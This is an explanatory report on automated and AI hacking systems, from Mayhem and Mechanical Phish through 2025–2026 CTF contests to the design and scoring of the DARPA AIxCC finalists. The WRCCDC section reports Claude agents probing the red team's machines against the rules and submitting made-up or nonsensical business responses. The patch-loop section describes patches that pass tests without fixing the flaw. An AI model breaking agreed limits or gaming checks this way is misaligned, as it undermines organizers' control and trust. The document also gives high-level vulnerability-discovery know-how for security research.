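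Mayhem's patches were good enough that PPP copied several of them, partly because its members knew that Mayhem did not plant back doors. They also saw other teams copying the patches. Most of this testimony comes from people with ties to Mayhem. ForAllSecure, which made Mayhem, produced Vamosi's podcast, and Brumley was both the company's chief executive and PPP's faculty mentor. Still, Mayhem would not have produced that exploit if it had merely been mishandling the interface, and the harder programs alone could explain much of the gap between Mayhem and PPP.

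Brumley credits people with abstraction, intuition and creativity, and machines with precision, brute force and scale. A person can invent a new kind of attack, while a machine looks only for the kinds of flaw it has been programmed to find. Machines were already far ahead on scale. Carnegie Mellon researchers had run Mayhem on 37,391 programs from the Debian operating system for about five minutes each. It found 13,875 new bugs at 28 cents apiece and turned some of them into 250 exploits that gave an attacker a command line, at $21 each. Brumley compares this with the $145,000 that a hacker called Loki earned for three exploits at a contest in 2016. However, Loki was attacking fully updated web browsers, which are far harder targets than the average Debian program.

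### What untrained people could add

Shellphish played the same DEF CON tournament with both people and a machine, Mechanical Phish, and finished tenth with 78,044 points. Mechanical Phish recorded what the human players typed into each program and used it as starting material for its own fuzzing. According to Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, more than half of the flaws the combined team found came from the machine working on human input. Rebert points out that with any such result, an outsider cannot tell whether the people or the machine deserve the credit.

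An experiment the following year gives a clearer answer. In *Rise of the HaCRS*, Shoshitaishvili, Salls and colleagues (2017) kept Mechanical Phish in control of the analysis but had it assign small tasks to people. The machine usually started with the single word "fuzz" as input and had to find out what input a program expected through mutation and equation solving. It typically got stuck for one of three reasons. First, some conditions were too complex for the solver. Second, some operations limited which inputs the solver could find. For example, when a program converts typed digits to a number, the conversion restricts the solver to digits like the ones it started with. Third, the machine could not recognize a program's purpose. Winning a game instead of losing it may lead to a whole new area of code, but Mechanical Phish could only try to flip one branch at a time.

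Just over 300 workers, hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, did not need to know any computer science. Each got a short description of a program, examples of earlier sessions with it and a terminal for using it, and tried to make the program do something it had not done before. A running score showed how much new code the worker had reached, and the interface listed messages in the program that it had not yet printed. The machine also suggested inputs, some of them guesses based on words it had found in the program. These aids roughly doubled the number of useful inputs for programs with an everyday meaning and nearly tripled it for the others.

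Five computer science students who knew how to program but not how to analyze a binary also took part. The test set was 85 of the 250 programs written for the Cyber Grand Challenge. All 85 had at least one flaw.

| Source of the inputs | Programs crashed, out of 85 | Median share of code reached |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained workers | 0 | 47% |
| Untrained workers and students | 1 | 47% |
| Fuzzer | 28 | 43% |
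| Fuzzer and symbolic execution (Mechanical Phish as it was) | 36 | 45% |
| Fuzzer and people | 48 | 52% |
| Fuzzer, symbolic execution and people | 56 | 53% |

Human help raised the number of programs crashed by 55%, from 36 to 56. The untrained workers reached more code than the fuzzer but crashed nothing, because they used the programs roughly as the developers intended. The fuzzer then altered the workers' inputs in ways the developers had not allowed for.

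People's everyday knowledge helped them with a pizza-ordering program that required the crust first, then the cheese and then the toppings. They reached 52% of the code, compared with 19% for the automated tools. Another program stored song lyrics and banned certain words. Its flaw appeared only when someone entered enough words that resembled the banned ones. The program printed a gloomy message on starting up, which led workers to type gloomy words. The researchers then ran the fuzzer for an hour on the workers' inputs and for another hour on machine-generated inputs. Only the first run found the flaw, even though both sets of inputs had reached about the same amount of code. A test with a calculator program had the same result. The workers typed in well-formed sums, and the fuzzer broke the program by adding one symbol that none of them had tried.

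Human help made no difference to how many programs the fuzzer crashed among six that required technical knowledge and did nothing an outsider could follow. The fuzzer crashed one of them with or without help, while symbolic execution raised the number to three.

The choice of programs favored people, since the researchers kept only those with a text interface that a person could use. People could also read the authors' descriptions of the programs, which the automated tools could not. The researchers counted crashes rather than working exploits. Even so, the human help was cheap. All the experiments took about $2,000 in wages and produced 21,268 distinct inputs. The students made little difference to the totals, but they found one flaw without the fuzzer's help by creating a variable with a blank name.

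The workers mostly supplied common knowledge about pizzas, arithmetic and the meaning of words. A large language model learns much of this from its training text, which is one reason to expect its record against people to differ from Mayhem's.

### Puzzle contests in 2025 and 2026

Most of the recent matches between people and AI agents have used the Jeopardy format. The organizers set separate puzzles, and each solution yields a secret string worth points. Players have no systems to defend or keep running.

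In March 2025 the research group Palisade Research and the training company Hack The Box held a contest called "AI vs Humans", with 20 puzzles in cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does). Anthropic reports that its model Claude solved 19 of them, placing 30th of 161 teams and fourth of the eight AI teams. An agent called CAI also solved 19 and came first among the AI teams, according to *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), a paper from its makers. CAI was sixth overall when they paused it after three hours, and it had solved one puzzle four minutes before any human team.

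The leading agents tied on points, so speed decided their order. *Cybersecurity AI* interprets the close scores as a sign that agents had reached a ceiling on standard puzzles. The scores may equally reflect a limit of the test, because a team that has solved 19 of 20 puzzles has only one left on which to show that it is better.

Outside teams designed most of the agents, but Palisade also ran some itself. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) reports that a Palisade researcher used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to take second place among the AI teams. This entry was apparently separate from Anthropic's own, so how people set up a model probably affected its rank. Thousands of people competed across this tournament and a second, larger one run by Palisade, and the agents beat most of them, according to The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human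 teams in hacking competitions*.

An open contest attracts many casual players, so beating most entrants is a modest achievement. Three weeks after "AI vs Humans", Claude entered PlaidCTF, a much harder contest, and solved none of the challenges despite many attempts, according to Anthropic.

By early 2026, agents could do well against good human teams on new puzzles. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) tested 12 combinations of agent and model on the puzzles from a live contest. The best combination scored 4,900 points, enough for second place among the top ten human teams, and cost $96.32 in model access. The stronger agents needed about a fifth of the human teams' total working time. Results varied sharply with the agent's design. Agents that planned far ahead and could work interactively with their tools did best, while those with a fixed set of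 tools tended to get stuck early. With a weak model, every design did about equally badly. People and agents also found different puzzles hard. Agents had particular trouble with tasks that required a lot of back-and-forth with a running system, which people often managed comfortably.

Two results from the summer of 2026 show that the best people were still ahead of AI in some contests. In the July final of Codegate, a South Korean hacking competition, the first AI entrant came 18th in the general division, according to *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* (유, 2026). In Hack The Box's Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, the top human team solved more challenges than the top AI team, although teams with AI were faster, according to *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026).

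In the second contest, 17 of the top 25 teams used agents, so it was not really a contest between people and machines. Hack The Box's chief executive told Pogorelec that AI appears mostly alongside strong practitioners. His company sells training to such people, but the figures fit his description. The figures don't measure how much the agents helped, because strong teams may have been the first to adopt them.

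### Defending live services

A contest tests defense only if the defenders are under attack. The closest recent equivalent to the 2016 format is in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), where AI agents had to break into each other's services while protecting their own. A model called alias1 played GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on ten machines, in 20-minute matches. All the agents ran in the same software, so the comparison was between models. Most matches were ties, but that is weak evidence that the models defend equally well, because 20 minutes is a short time to break into anything. The experiment included no human teams, so it doesn't show how the agents compare with people.

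Claude competed against student teams in the Western Regional Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition in March 2025. Each student team takes over a small organization's network and keeps its services running while a "red team" of experienced hackers attacks. The students must also complete business tasks such as writing reports, and they may not attack anyone themselves. According to Anthropic, Claude placed sixth of nine after 16 hours over two days.

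A year later two research fellows at Anthropic entered a team of 30 to 40 Claude agents, which came fifth of nine. The fullest account is *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals* (Qweary, 2026), written by a member of the red team. The Claude team had unlimited use of the model, while each of the eight student teams had $100 of credit for it. Some of the roughly 30 red team members used Swarnam, a set of attacking agents that Qweary had built on Claude Code.

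Fifth place probably overstates how well the agents defended. They kept fewer services running than most of the student teams did, and compared poorly on points lost to the attackers. They did better on the business tasks, where Qweary believes they submitted more responses than all the other teams combined, although the organizers judged over half of these to be nonsensical, made up or incomplete. The agents were also excused from looking after a camera, a special printer and a control panel for a simulated power plant, because these needed physical connections. On the second day the attackers repeatedly set off the student teams' control panels.

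The agents also made mistakes of judgment. They scanned and probed the red team's machines, which the rules forbade, and the organizers had to intervene. The agents also temporarily shut down their own services after the attackers sent them a misleading message.

Four of the eight student volunteers on the attacking red team used Swarnam and four did not, which was the start of a controlled comparison. Qweary, who wrote the tool and so is not a neutral judge, calls the difference in output immense but gives no figures for the two groups. Qweary's own count of successful findings rose from between five and ten per event to more than 30 in one day.

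The move from sixth place to fifth is weak evidence of how much Claude improved as a defender in that year, because the opponents were different and, in 2026, the students and the attackers were also using Claude. The event also rewards different skills from DARPA's contests. A team can do well by changing passwords, closing unneeded access and removing intruders, without finding a new flaw in a program or writing a patch for one.

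## How did the 2025 systems find and fix flaws in source code?

The 2025 finalists fuzzed the code, usually with help from large language models, and most also had models write inputs meant to crash it. Language models wrote the patches, and the teams relied mainly on conventional tests to decide which ones to submit. The teams differed most over what to do when no test could confirm a model's answer.

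### One task from arrival to submission

DARPA modeled the tasks on events in open-source development. A full scan represented the check after a new release, and a delta scan represented the review of a proposed change. Zhang and colleagues count 16 full scans and 32 delta scans in the scored round. The other five of the 53 challenges had no harnesses, and teams earned no points for them.

The projects followed the conventions of OSS-Fuzz, Google's continuous fuzzing service for open-source software, so their harnesses and build scripts had a standard form. A system had 12 hours for a full scan and six for a delta scan, and could receive up to eight tasks at once, according to *ATLANTIS*, Team Atlanta's technical report on the winning system (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025).

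A delta scan typically went like this:

1. The contest's server sent the source code, the proposed change, a tool for building and running the harnesses, and a deadline.
2. The cyber reasoning system (CRS) compiled several versions of the program, for example one with a sanitizer and one that recorded which code each input reached.
3. It searched for an input that crashed the changed program, then tried the same input on the unchanged program. If both crashed, the flaw was old and earned nothing.
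4. It submitted the input as a proof of vulnerability (PoV), and the server reran it to confirm the crash.
5. It wrote and submitted a patch. The server applied the patch, rebuilt the program and ran the project's functional tests.
6. It linked the PoV and the patch in a bundle, which told the organizers that the two concerned the same flaw.

A flaw in old code still counted if the change exposed it. In DARPA's example, new configuration settings switch on faulty code that no input could reach before. The changes with planted flaws were 163 to 1,407 lines long. Those without planted flaws, where systems could find only naturally occurring ones, ranged from 3,200 lines to over a million.

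During a task, the server could also send a static-analysis report. Static-analysis tools examine code without running it, and they raise many false alarms. Each report gave a type of flaw and a place in the code, and the CRS had to judge whether the flaw was really there. Of the 13 reports the organizers sent, eight were true and five were false.

In the 2025 final, a CRS could submit a patch without a PoV. In the 2024 semifinal, a CRS first had to produce its own PoV, which disadvantaged systems that were good at repairing flaws but weak at finding them.

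### How DARPA scored a task

PoVs, patches and verdicts on reports lost value steadily as the deadline approached. The June 2025 scoring guide multiplies their points by

τ = 0.5 + (time remaining) / (2 × time allowed),

which falls from 1 at the start to 0.5 at the deadline. For a verdict, the clock starts when the report arrives.

| Submission | Points if right | Range |
|---|---|---|
| PoV | 2τ | 1 to 2 |
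| Patch | 6τ | 3 to 6 |
| Verdict on a report | τ | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle | Half the combined value of the PoV and patch, plus 1 to 3 for a link to a true report | Up to 7, or as much as −7 if wrong |

Bundles earned a bonus of 1 point for linking a report to a PoV, 2 for linking it to a patch, and 3 for linking it to both.

The sum for each task was then multiplied by an accuracy factor, 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* is the share of counted submissions that were right.

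If a CRS submits a PoV after a quarter of the time and a patch after half, the PoV earns 2 × 0.875 = 1.75 points and the patch 6 × 0.75 = 4.5. Correctly bundling them adds half their sum, 3.125, for a total of 9.375. If the CRS also makes two wrong submissions, *r* is 3/5 and the accuracy factor is 1 − 0.4⁴ = 0.974. The two mistakes therefore lower the final score by only about a quarter of a point, to about 9.1.

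With 20 wrong submissions, the same three right ones would earn only 4.0 points. A bad patch in a bundle lowers the score even more. If the patch in the example fails, it loses its 4.5 points, the bundle scores −0.875, and only one of the five submissions is right, so the total drops from 9.1 points to about 0.5.

A second PoV for the same flaw carried no accuracy penalty, but DARPA scored only the latest one, which was worth less because it came later. A patch that compiled but failed the functional tests also carried no accuracy penalty, since programmers routinely revise patches after a failed test. A redundant patch did carry one. Because of this difference, all seven systems submitted new PoVs immediately, while most took more care over when to send a patch.

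### Fuzzing with help from language models

All seven systems ran many copies of a fuzzer in parallel. A fuzzer makes slow progress on a program that takes a PDF file or a network message, because the program checks its input and rejects most randomly changed versions before any interesting code runs. The teams used language models to get past these checks.

Six teams had a model read the code and write starting inputs, known as seeds. The model usually wrote a short Python program to generate the input instead of writing the input directly. Python has libraries for building zip files, for instance, so a model can produce a valid archive without working out each byte.

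Four teams also used models when fuzzing stopped reaching new code. The CRS identified code that no input had reached, and a model tried to write an input that would reach it. Theori (2025) reports that RoboDuck's model commonly reached new code even when the fuzzer started from a large collection of inputs that no longer led to new code. Three teams had models describe the whole input format as a grammar or a decoder, so that the fuzzer could vary a message's contents while keeping its structure intact.

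Atlantis also used models to build dictionaries, which are lists of strings for the fuzzer to insert. Most fuzzers use one dictionary for a whole program, but Atlantis made one for each function and used it only when the current input had reached that function. To limit invented entries, it asked the model several times which values a function compares its input with, and kept only the values that appeared in every answer.

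Symbolic execution was central to the leading machines of 2016, but Atlantis was the only 2025 system to use it for generating inputs. Real software makes this method hard to apply. SymCC, an existing tool that Team Atlanta adapted, initially failed on 161 of the 411 OSS-Fuzz projects the team tried, but repairs cut the failures to two. Real programs also call far more outside functions than DECREE allowed. SymCC needs descriptions of these functions, but it came with descriptions of only 30 C library functions and lacked many common ones.

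Team Atlanta had a language model write the missing descriptions and tested them by comparing runs of the program on different inputs. The team added 13 functions this way before the contest. Many of the model's descriptions were wrong and people had to correct them, and the tests used a lot of time and memory, so the team did not let Atlantis write new descriptions during the final.

### Language models that write the crashing input

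Atlantis, Buttercup, RoboDuck, FuzzingBrain and Artiphishell had a model write PoVs directly. Most began by collecting suspected flaws from language models, static-analysis tools or both. They discarded the least plausible and gave the rest to an agent, which tried to write an input that triggered each flaw. The agent could read the source code, and several teams also let it use a debugger or see which code its last attempt had reached. Atlantis, RoboDuck and Artiphishell split the job into reaching the suspicious code and then making it crash.

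Theori's *Inside the brain of a hacking robot* (2025) follows an example from a practice round on FreeRDP, a program for controlling a computer remotely. A static-analysis tool had reported a possible integer overflow, meaning that a calculation might give a number too large for the space reserved for it. The report gave little more than the function and line number. RoboDuck's agent then worked through the problem:

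1. It asked a helper agent to explain the suspected flaw and another to find a harness that could reach it.
2. It wrote a simple test input to see how the program would respond.
3. A debugging agent reported that the program had rejected the input early, because it lacked an identifier that the protocol requires. The debugging agent also explained where the identifier belonged.
4. The main agent corrected the input and kept testing until the program crashed.

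This took about 40 minutes and $4.25 in model fees. The flaw was real, not planted, and FreeRDP's developers fixed it only after the contest copy was made and the model's training data ended, so the model was unlikely to be recalling a published answer. Theori's fuzzing had never found the flaw, despite many hours on many processor cores. But Theori chose this run from a large collection, and says RoboDuck noticed the same flaw in several other runs but rarely managed to trigger it.

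### How the two methods feed each other

All five systems that had models write PoVs also passed the models' inputs to their fuzzers, including the failed ones. A failed input may have the right format and reach the right function but contain a number that is slightly too small. A fuzzer's random changes are good at fixing that kind of error. In Theori's system, a fuzzer sometimes used such an input to crash the target before the agent that wrote it could.

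Atlantis, RoboDuck and Artiphishell also passed information from their fuzzers to their models. This included which code the fuzzers had reached, and inputs that reached a suspected flaw without triggering it. The agent then only had to work out how to cause the crash.

The exchange resembles the one inside Mechanical Phish in 2016, where a fuzzer and an equation solver took turns extending each other's inputs. A language model can handle problems that are hard to write as equations, such as working out a file format from the code that reads it. Its answers are less reliable than a solver's, but that matters little here because running the input immediately shows whether it works.

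It is unclear how much the cooperation helped. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the systems' advantage over plain fuzzing to language models, because few teams improved their fuzzers in other ways. They did not test this more directly by running the systems with individual parts switched off.

### The patch loop

All seven systems wrote patches in a similar loop. They worked out the cause of a crash, had a model write a fix and tested it. If the fix failed, they tried again with the error messages. Most also checked whether a patch duplicated an earlier one before submitting it.

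Finding the cause is a separate step because a program often crashes far from the mistake. One function may store a wrong length, and another may crash much later when it uses that length. Atlantis, Buttercup, RoboDuck and Artiphishell had separate components for this analysis, and all but Atlantis compared several PoVs for the same flaw. All seven systems let the model search the project's code while writing a fix, and gave it the crash report and the results of failed attempts.

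To validate a patch, every system rebuilt the program and reran at least one PoV. All but BugBuster also ran the project's own tests. To save time, several systems used only some of the available PoVs while revising a patch, then used more before submitting it. Artiphishell then fuzzed the patched program for five minutes to look for crashes that the fix had missed. FuzzingBrain did the same for 25 seconds, but only for patches without a PoV.

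A patch can pass these tests without fixing the flaw. Team Atlanta gives the example of a patch that wraps a Java program in code that catches every error, which stops the crash but leaves the flaw in place. The team told its agents to avoid such patches, and in Atlantis, FuzzingBrain and Artiphishell, a language model reviewed at least some of the patches. The organizers later tested patches against all teams' PoVs for the flaw, and this test was harder to pass.

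Removing duplicates was difficult because one flaw can cause many different crashes, and separate flaws can cause similar ones. Most systems first compared stack traces, which list the functions running when the program crashed. Atlantis and Buttercup also tested new PoVs against existing patches. If a patch stopped a new PoV, they treated that PoV as another example of the flaw already patched. This works well when patches are narrow, but a patch that rejects too many inputs could also stop a PoV for an unrelated flaw, which would then never get its own fix.

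Four systems looked for the smallest set of patches that would stop all their proofs of vulnerability (PoVs). Atlantis and Buttercup recalculated this set whenever a new PoV appeared and submitted the result immediately. BugBuster recalculated it every hour. Artiphishell waited at least 60 minutes before submitting, accepting fewer points for speed so that it had more PoVs to compare.

### Patching without proof

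RoboDuck, FuzzingBrain and Lacrosse also submitted patches for suspected flaws that they had not managed to trigger. This helps when a flaw is obvious in the code but hard to reach from a harness, but without an input that triggers the flaw, the systems lose the best way to test the patch.

The accuracy penalty discouraged such guesses less than one might expect. A CRS with the PoV, patch and bundle from the earlier example might submit an unproven patch for another flaw just before the deadline, when a correct patch is worth 3 points. The guess raises its expected score if the patch has more than about a 12% chance of being correct, however many wrong submissions the CRS has already made on that task. If it has made none, a chance of just over 1% is enough.

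The calculation holds only if each guess is for a flaw the CRS has not yet patched. If the CRS submits ten versions of the same fix, only one can score, and the other nine lower its accuracy. Theori's invalid patches came mostly in bursts on a few tasks, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that RoboDuck wrote patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates. Without the accuracy penalty, Theori would have finished second.

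All three teams limited the risk by waiting before they submitted unproven patches. RoboDuck held them back for at least 45 minutes and took into account how well its proven patches had done. FuzzingBrain waited until half the time had passed, and Lacrosse until 30 minutes before the deadline. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals*, which relies on interviews with the teams, reports that Theori allowed up to two unproven patches for each proven one.

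Atlantis could also write patches without PoVs, but Team Atlanta turned the feature off after long debate and tests on its own benchmark. The team credits this caution for its accuracy factor of 0.9999, although only about 91% of its submissions were right. Judging by the formula, a few well-chosen patches without PoVs would probably have lowered its score very little.

### Seven designs

The table compares the systems in the order in which they finished, as described by Zhang and colleagues.

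| System | Do models write PoVs directly? | How it writes patches | Patches without a PoV? | How it judges static-analysis reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | Yes | Eight different agents | No | Looks for a matching PoV |
| Buttercup | Yes | Four agents in sequence | No | Looks for a matching PoV |
| RoboDuck | Yes | An agent with helpers | Yes | Compares them with its own suspected flaws |
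| FuzzingBrain | Yes | One agent design, many strategies | Yes | Looks for a matching PoV, then asks a model |
| Artiphishell | Yes | Two different patchers | No | Asks a model |
| BugBuster | No | One agent design, 16 configurations | No | Asks a model, then looks for a matching PoV |
| Lacrosse | No | One process, cheaper models first | Yes | Asks a model |

The last column shows the same disagreement about trust. A matching PoV is good evidence that a report is true, but failing to find one doesn't show that the report is false. Atlantis and Buttercup therefore never marked a report false, which meant giving up any chance of points on the five false ones. RoboDuck initially marked a report false if it matched none of its suspected flaws, then changed the verdict if evidence turned up later, with each change counting as one wrong submission.

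### Atlantis: several systems in one

Team Atlanta worried most that a single bug could disable its whole CRS, so it built three separate bug-finding systems that shared as little as possible. Atlantis-C handled C programs, Atlantis-Java handled Java, and Atlantis-Multilang handled both. Another subsystem wrote patches, and a fifth judged static-analysis reports.

The team deliberately gave the bug-finders opposite designs. Atlantis-C inserted a lot of its own measuring code when it compiled a program, which gives a fuzzer better guidance but can break the build. Atlantis-C also ran three fuzzers in parallel and shared useful inputs among them, since each fuzzer does well on different programs. Atlantis-Multilang made few changes to the build and relied more on language models. Atlantis-Java concentrated on calls to sensitive functions, such as those that run a database query or a system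 command, because many Java flaws involve passing unsafe input to them.

Kim and colleagues found log records of 118 proofs of vulnerability (PoVs) that passed the contest's checks in the final, and Atlantis-Multilang produced 84 of them. The logs are incomplete, and this subsystem also had the largest budget for language models, so these figures do not show that its cautious design was better.

Each task had its own manager program on separate machines, so a failure on one task would not stop the others. The manager built the code, divided the task's budget among the subsystems and started them. When a subsystem found a crash, the manager reran the input that caused it in a copy of the contest's environment and compared the stack trace with those of earlier crashes. It submitted new PoVs, sent them to the patching system and updated the bundles as patches and verdicts came in.

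Atlantis's patching system had six agents written by the team and two open-source ones, Aider and SWE-Agent. The agents used different models and methods so that one might succeed where another failed. One of the team's agents used a small model that the team had trained to find relevant code. No other team used a custom-trained model in the final. Testing a patch on a large project could take ten minutes or more, which limited how many agents were worth running.

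Atlantis submitted the first patch that passed its tests, without comparing it with later ones. Kim and colleagues say this was because patches lost value over time and because a system that waits for every agent may wait forever if one fails.

Despite this duplication, one line of code could have stopped Atlantis from patching anything. Atlantis was supposed to leave harness files alone, and it recognized them by the word "fuzz" in the file's path. Hours before the submission deadline, the team noticed that the organizers had put "ossfuzz" in the names of their test projects, which would have made Atlantis treat every file as a harness. The project names in the final did not contain the word, but the team could not have known that in advance.

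### Buttercup: a fixed plan with models for some steps

Trail of Bits divided the work into small problems and chose the most suitable tool for each one. In *Buckle Up, Buttercup* (2025), the company says it doesn't expect language models to do things they aren't good at.

Buttercup used the standard fuzzers that come with OSS-Fuzz. Its fuzzing programs picked harnesses from the active tasks, ran each for a short time, and merged the useful inputs into a shared collection. Language models added to the collection by writing the first inputs for a harness, writing inputs to reach more of a chosen function, and looking for flaws that they then tried to prove. The search for flaws used the most resources because it meant exploring the code and testing many ideas.

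Buttercup's patcher passed each crash through four agents, which found the cause, chose a strategy, wrote the patch and studied any failure. Ordinary code mostly decided which agent ran next, although a model decided what to do after an error. Using ordinary code made the process more predictable than letting a model plan its own work. To change the code, the model returned the old passage and its replacement, so it did not have to produce line numbers, which models often get wrong.

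The patcher in Trail of Bits' system, Buttercup, took fewer than 6,000 lines of Python. Trail of Bits chose GPT-4.1, a mid-priced model, as the patcher's preferred model because it believed it didn't need the most powerful models if it broke the problem into small enough parts. Buttercup came second and cost well under half as much as Atlantis, which is at least consistent with that belief.

Despite its simple design, Buttercup stopped after three challenges in the second practice round because of a problem with a filename's length. When Trail of Bits later reran the round, Buttercup succeeded on all the challenges.

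### RoboDuck: models first, fuzzing as backup

Theori's team chose to rely on language models even though some members had experience with older methods from working on Mayhem, the 2016 winner. The team expected models to keep improving, and a system that depended on them would improve automatically as they did.

RoboDuck first collected a very large number of suspected flaws. Some came from Infer, a static-analysis tool that reports operations it cannot prove safe. About 99.9% of Infer's reports were false alarms under Theori's settings. Other suspected flaws came from language models, which read the code one function at a time or in chunks of several related files. For a delta scan, two agents studied the change in parallel, one of them using a version of the change with the irrelevant parts removed.

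The next problem was to discard false alarms cheaply. RoboDuck asked a model whether each report was "likely" or "unlikely" to be real, and used the probabilities the model assigned to those two words to give the report a score between 0 and 1. This cost about a tenth of a cent per report. An agent that could search the code then examined at most the top-scoring 20%, for about 50 cents each. For 10,000 reports, scoring would cost about $10 and the agent's work up to $1,000, compared with $5,000 if the agent examined every report. The filter also discarded real flaws that scored too low.

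For each report that survived, RoboDuck started three agents, using different models, that each tried to write a PoV. When one succeeded, the others stopped. The agents shared Python code that converted values such as a username and password into the bytes the harness expected. RoboDuck wrote and tested this code once per harness so the agents could concentrate on the flaw.

Theori's *Building Effective LLM Agents* (2025) explains why the agents could not run arbitrary commands. An agent searching the Linux source code for the word "main" might get back nine megabytes of text, far more than a model can read at once. RoboDuck's search tool would instead return an error with an instruction to narrow the search. If an agent kept failing to write a PoV, the system prompted it to propose three possible reasons and test each one with the debugger.

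RoboDuck began writing a patch at the same time as the PoV. On a practice task with the database program SQLite, it found a real flaw that allowed writing past the end of a block of memory, and patched it before any PoV existed. When an agent later produced a PoV, rerunning it showed that the patch was incomplete, so RoboDuck wrote another. In a second SQLite case, the early patch passed.

Theori says RoboDuck was the only finalist able to produce PoVs without fuzzing or similar methods. That seems too strong, since Zhang and colleagues describe agents that write PoVs in four other systems, and Trail of Bits estimates that FuzzingBrain got about 90% of its PoVs directly from models. RoboDuck did rely on suspected flaws more than most of the systems in the rest of its work, since its patches, bundles and verdicts on reports all started from the same list of them.

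### The other four systems

FuzzingBrain came from one of the smallest teams, and AI tools wrote over 90% of its code. It tried 23 strategies, each in a separate Python script, and ran many models and agents in parallel because any one attempt was unreliable. It also used plain parallel fuzzing as a backup. The team's DEF CON talk, hosted by o2lab, describes a bug in FuzzingBrain that replaced successful PoVs with failed ones, so the system submitted many inputs that did not work.

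Artiphishell, Shellphish's successor to Mechanical Phish, had 53 components and tried almost every technique that any finalist used. One component, Grammar Guy, had a model write a grammar for a program's input and revise it based on which code the fuzzer had not yet reached. Artiphishell was also the only system whose models annotated the program to mark which internal states mattered, so that the fuzzer could look for new states as well as new code. It had two patchers. One was a set of cooperating agents, and the other was a simpler patcher that used program analysis to choose what to show a model, which then wrote the patch in one attempt.

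BugBuster relied mainly on conventional fuzzing and used models for seeds and patches. It favored "super patches" that each fixed several flaws. This reduced the risk of a penalty for duplicates, but a patch earned the same points however many flaws it fixed, so separate patches could have earned more.

Lacrosse updated a cyber reasoning system that was almost ten years old and distributed the work with a Lisp program. Several language models voted on suspected flaws, but Lacrosse used the results only to write patches and left proofs of vulnerability to its fuzzers. It tried cheap models first and moved to more expensive ones when those failed.

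## How many flaws did the 2025 systems find, and why did they miss the rest?

Together, the seven systems in the 2025 final found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organizers planted (86%) and patched 43 (68%). No single system did nearly as well. Plain fuzzing can find just over half of the planted flaws, and language models probably account for most of what the systems found beyond that. Many of the misses had mundane causes, such as a full disk or a crashed scheduler, and there were only a handful of flaws that no method found.

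### The corrected totals

Some accounts give lower percentages because DARPA first counted 70 planted flaws. Andrew Carney, who managed the contest, used that count at the awards ceremony when he reported that the systems had found 77% of the flaws and patched 61% (*Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*). DARPA later corrected the total to 63, in a note that doesn't explain the change, and left the numbers found and patched the same. The seven flaws it removed may have belonged to the five challenges without harnesses, on which nobody could score. The old percentages still appear, for example, on a page of the ACTION AI Institute, whose research Shellphish used.

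DARPA's corrected announcement also wrongly says that the teams patched 68% of the vulnerabilities they identified. The 43 flaws they patched were 68% of all 63 flaws, and about 80% of the 54 they found. A patch counted if it passed the organizers' tests, but a patch could pass them and still be a poor repair.

In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems found 22 planted flaws and patched 15, according to DARPA (2024). Carney's total for that round was 59, so they found 37% and patched 25%. Most of the improvement by the final was in finding flaws. The share found more than doubled, while the share of found flaws that were patched rose modestly, from 68% to 80%.

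The two rounds were far from equal tests. *Two-year Recap*, by a member of the team 42-b3yond-6ug, describes semifinal budgets hundreds of times smaller than those in the final and a limit of about four hours per challenge. One of the five semifinal code bases was the Linux kernel, where only 42-b3yond-6ug found anything, and the final had no kernel challenge. A semifinal system also had to prove a flaw itself before it could score with a patch. But the semifinal total combined the results of nearly 40 systems, compared with seven in the final. Better language models and a year of engineering must have helped too, but the totals are not enough to tell how much.

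### What each system found

A pooled total counts a flaw as found if at least one system proved it, so a single system would probably find fewer. The flaw and patch counts below are the number of submissions Zhang and colleagues report for each team, multiplied by that team's accuracy. They include real flaws as well as planted ones.

| System | Score | Flaws proven | Patches accepted | Main fault during the final |
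|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 392.8 | 43 | 31 | Produced nothing on one Java project |
| Buttercup | 219.4 | 28 | 19 | Faded after the third of seven batches |
| RoboDuck | 210.7 | 34 | 20 | Faded after the fourth batch; bursts of invalid patches |
| FuzzingBrain | 153.7 | 28 | 14 | Bursts of invalid submissions |
| Artiphishell | 135.9 | 28 | 11 | Wrong setting for its language-model budget |
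| BugBuster | 105.0 | 41 | 3 | Bug in submitting patches |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | 1 | Scheduler ran out of memory |

Two teams' own reports match these figures. Trail of Bits (2025) counts 28 flaws and 19 patches for Buttercup, and All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain (2025) counts 28 flaws, six of them real, and 14 patches for FuzzingBrain.

Atlantis, the winning system, found 43 flaws. By Team Atlanta's account, about six were real rather than planted, which leaves roughly 37, or 59% of the planted total. Even if all 43 had been planted, the share would have been 68%. On average, between two and three systems proved each flaw that anyone found, but pooling all the systems' finds still raised the share of planted flaws found from about 59% to 86%.

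BugBuster proved almost as many flaws as Atlantis but finished sixth. A patch was worth three times as much as a proof of vulnerability (PoV) and also made a bundle possible, so a system that found flaws but failed to patch them fell far behind.

### The breakdowns

Mayhem stopped working halfway through the 2016 contest and still won because an idle machine kept earning points, but an idle system earned nothing in 2025. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in 2025 scores to whether a system kept working for the full 143 hours. Atlantis did so in every batch of challenges and finished with nearly 80% more points than Buttercup.

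Buttercup and RoboDuck were competitive early on. In the third batch, the organizers released a full scan of Wireshark, the largest code base in the contest, with 47 harnesses. The compiled files needed about a terabyte of disk space, which could crash a system that did not manage its disks carefully. Zhang and colleagues think this probably happened to both. According to its records, RoboDuck was also still making language-model requests for first-batch challenges during the third batch, so it may have been failing to clear away finished work, which would have made the disk shortage worse.

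These explanations are hypotheses, because each system ran as many programs on many machines and the teams chose which records to send to the organizers.

Because of their timing, the failures lost the systems many points. Wireshark alone had 12 planted flaws, more than any other project, and some of them came in later batches. Many were easy to find, so a mediocre system that was still running could earn points that a better system that had stopped could not.

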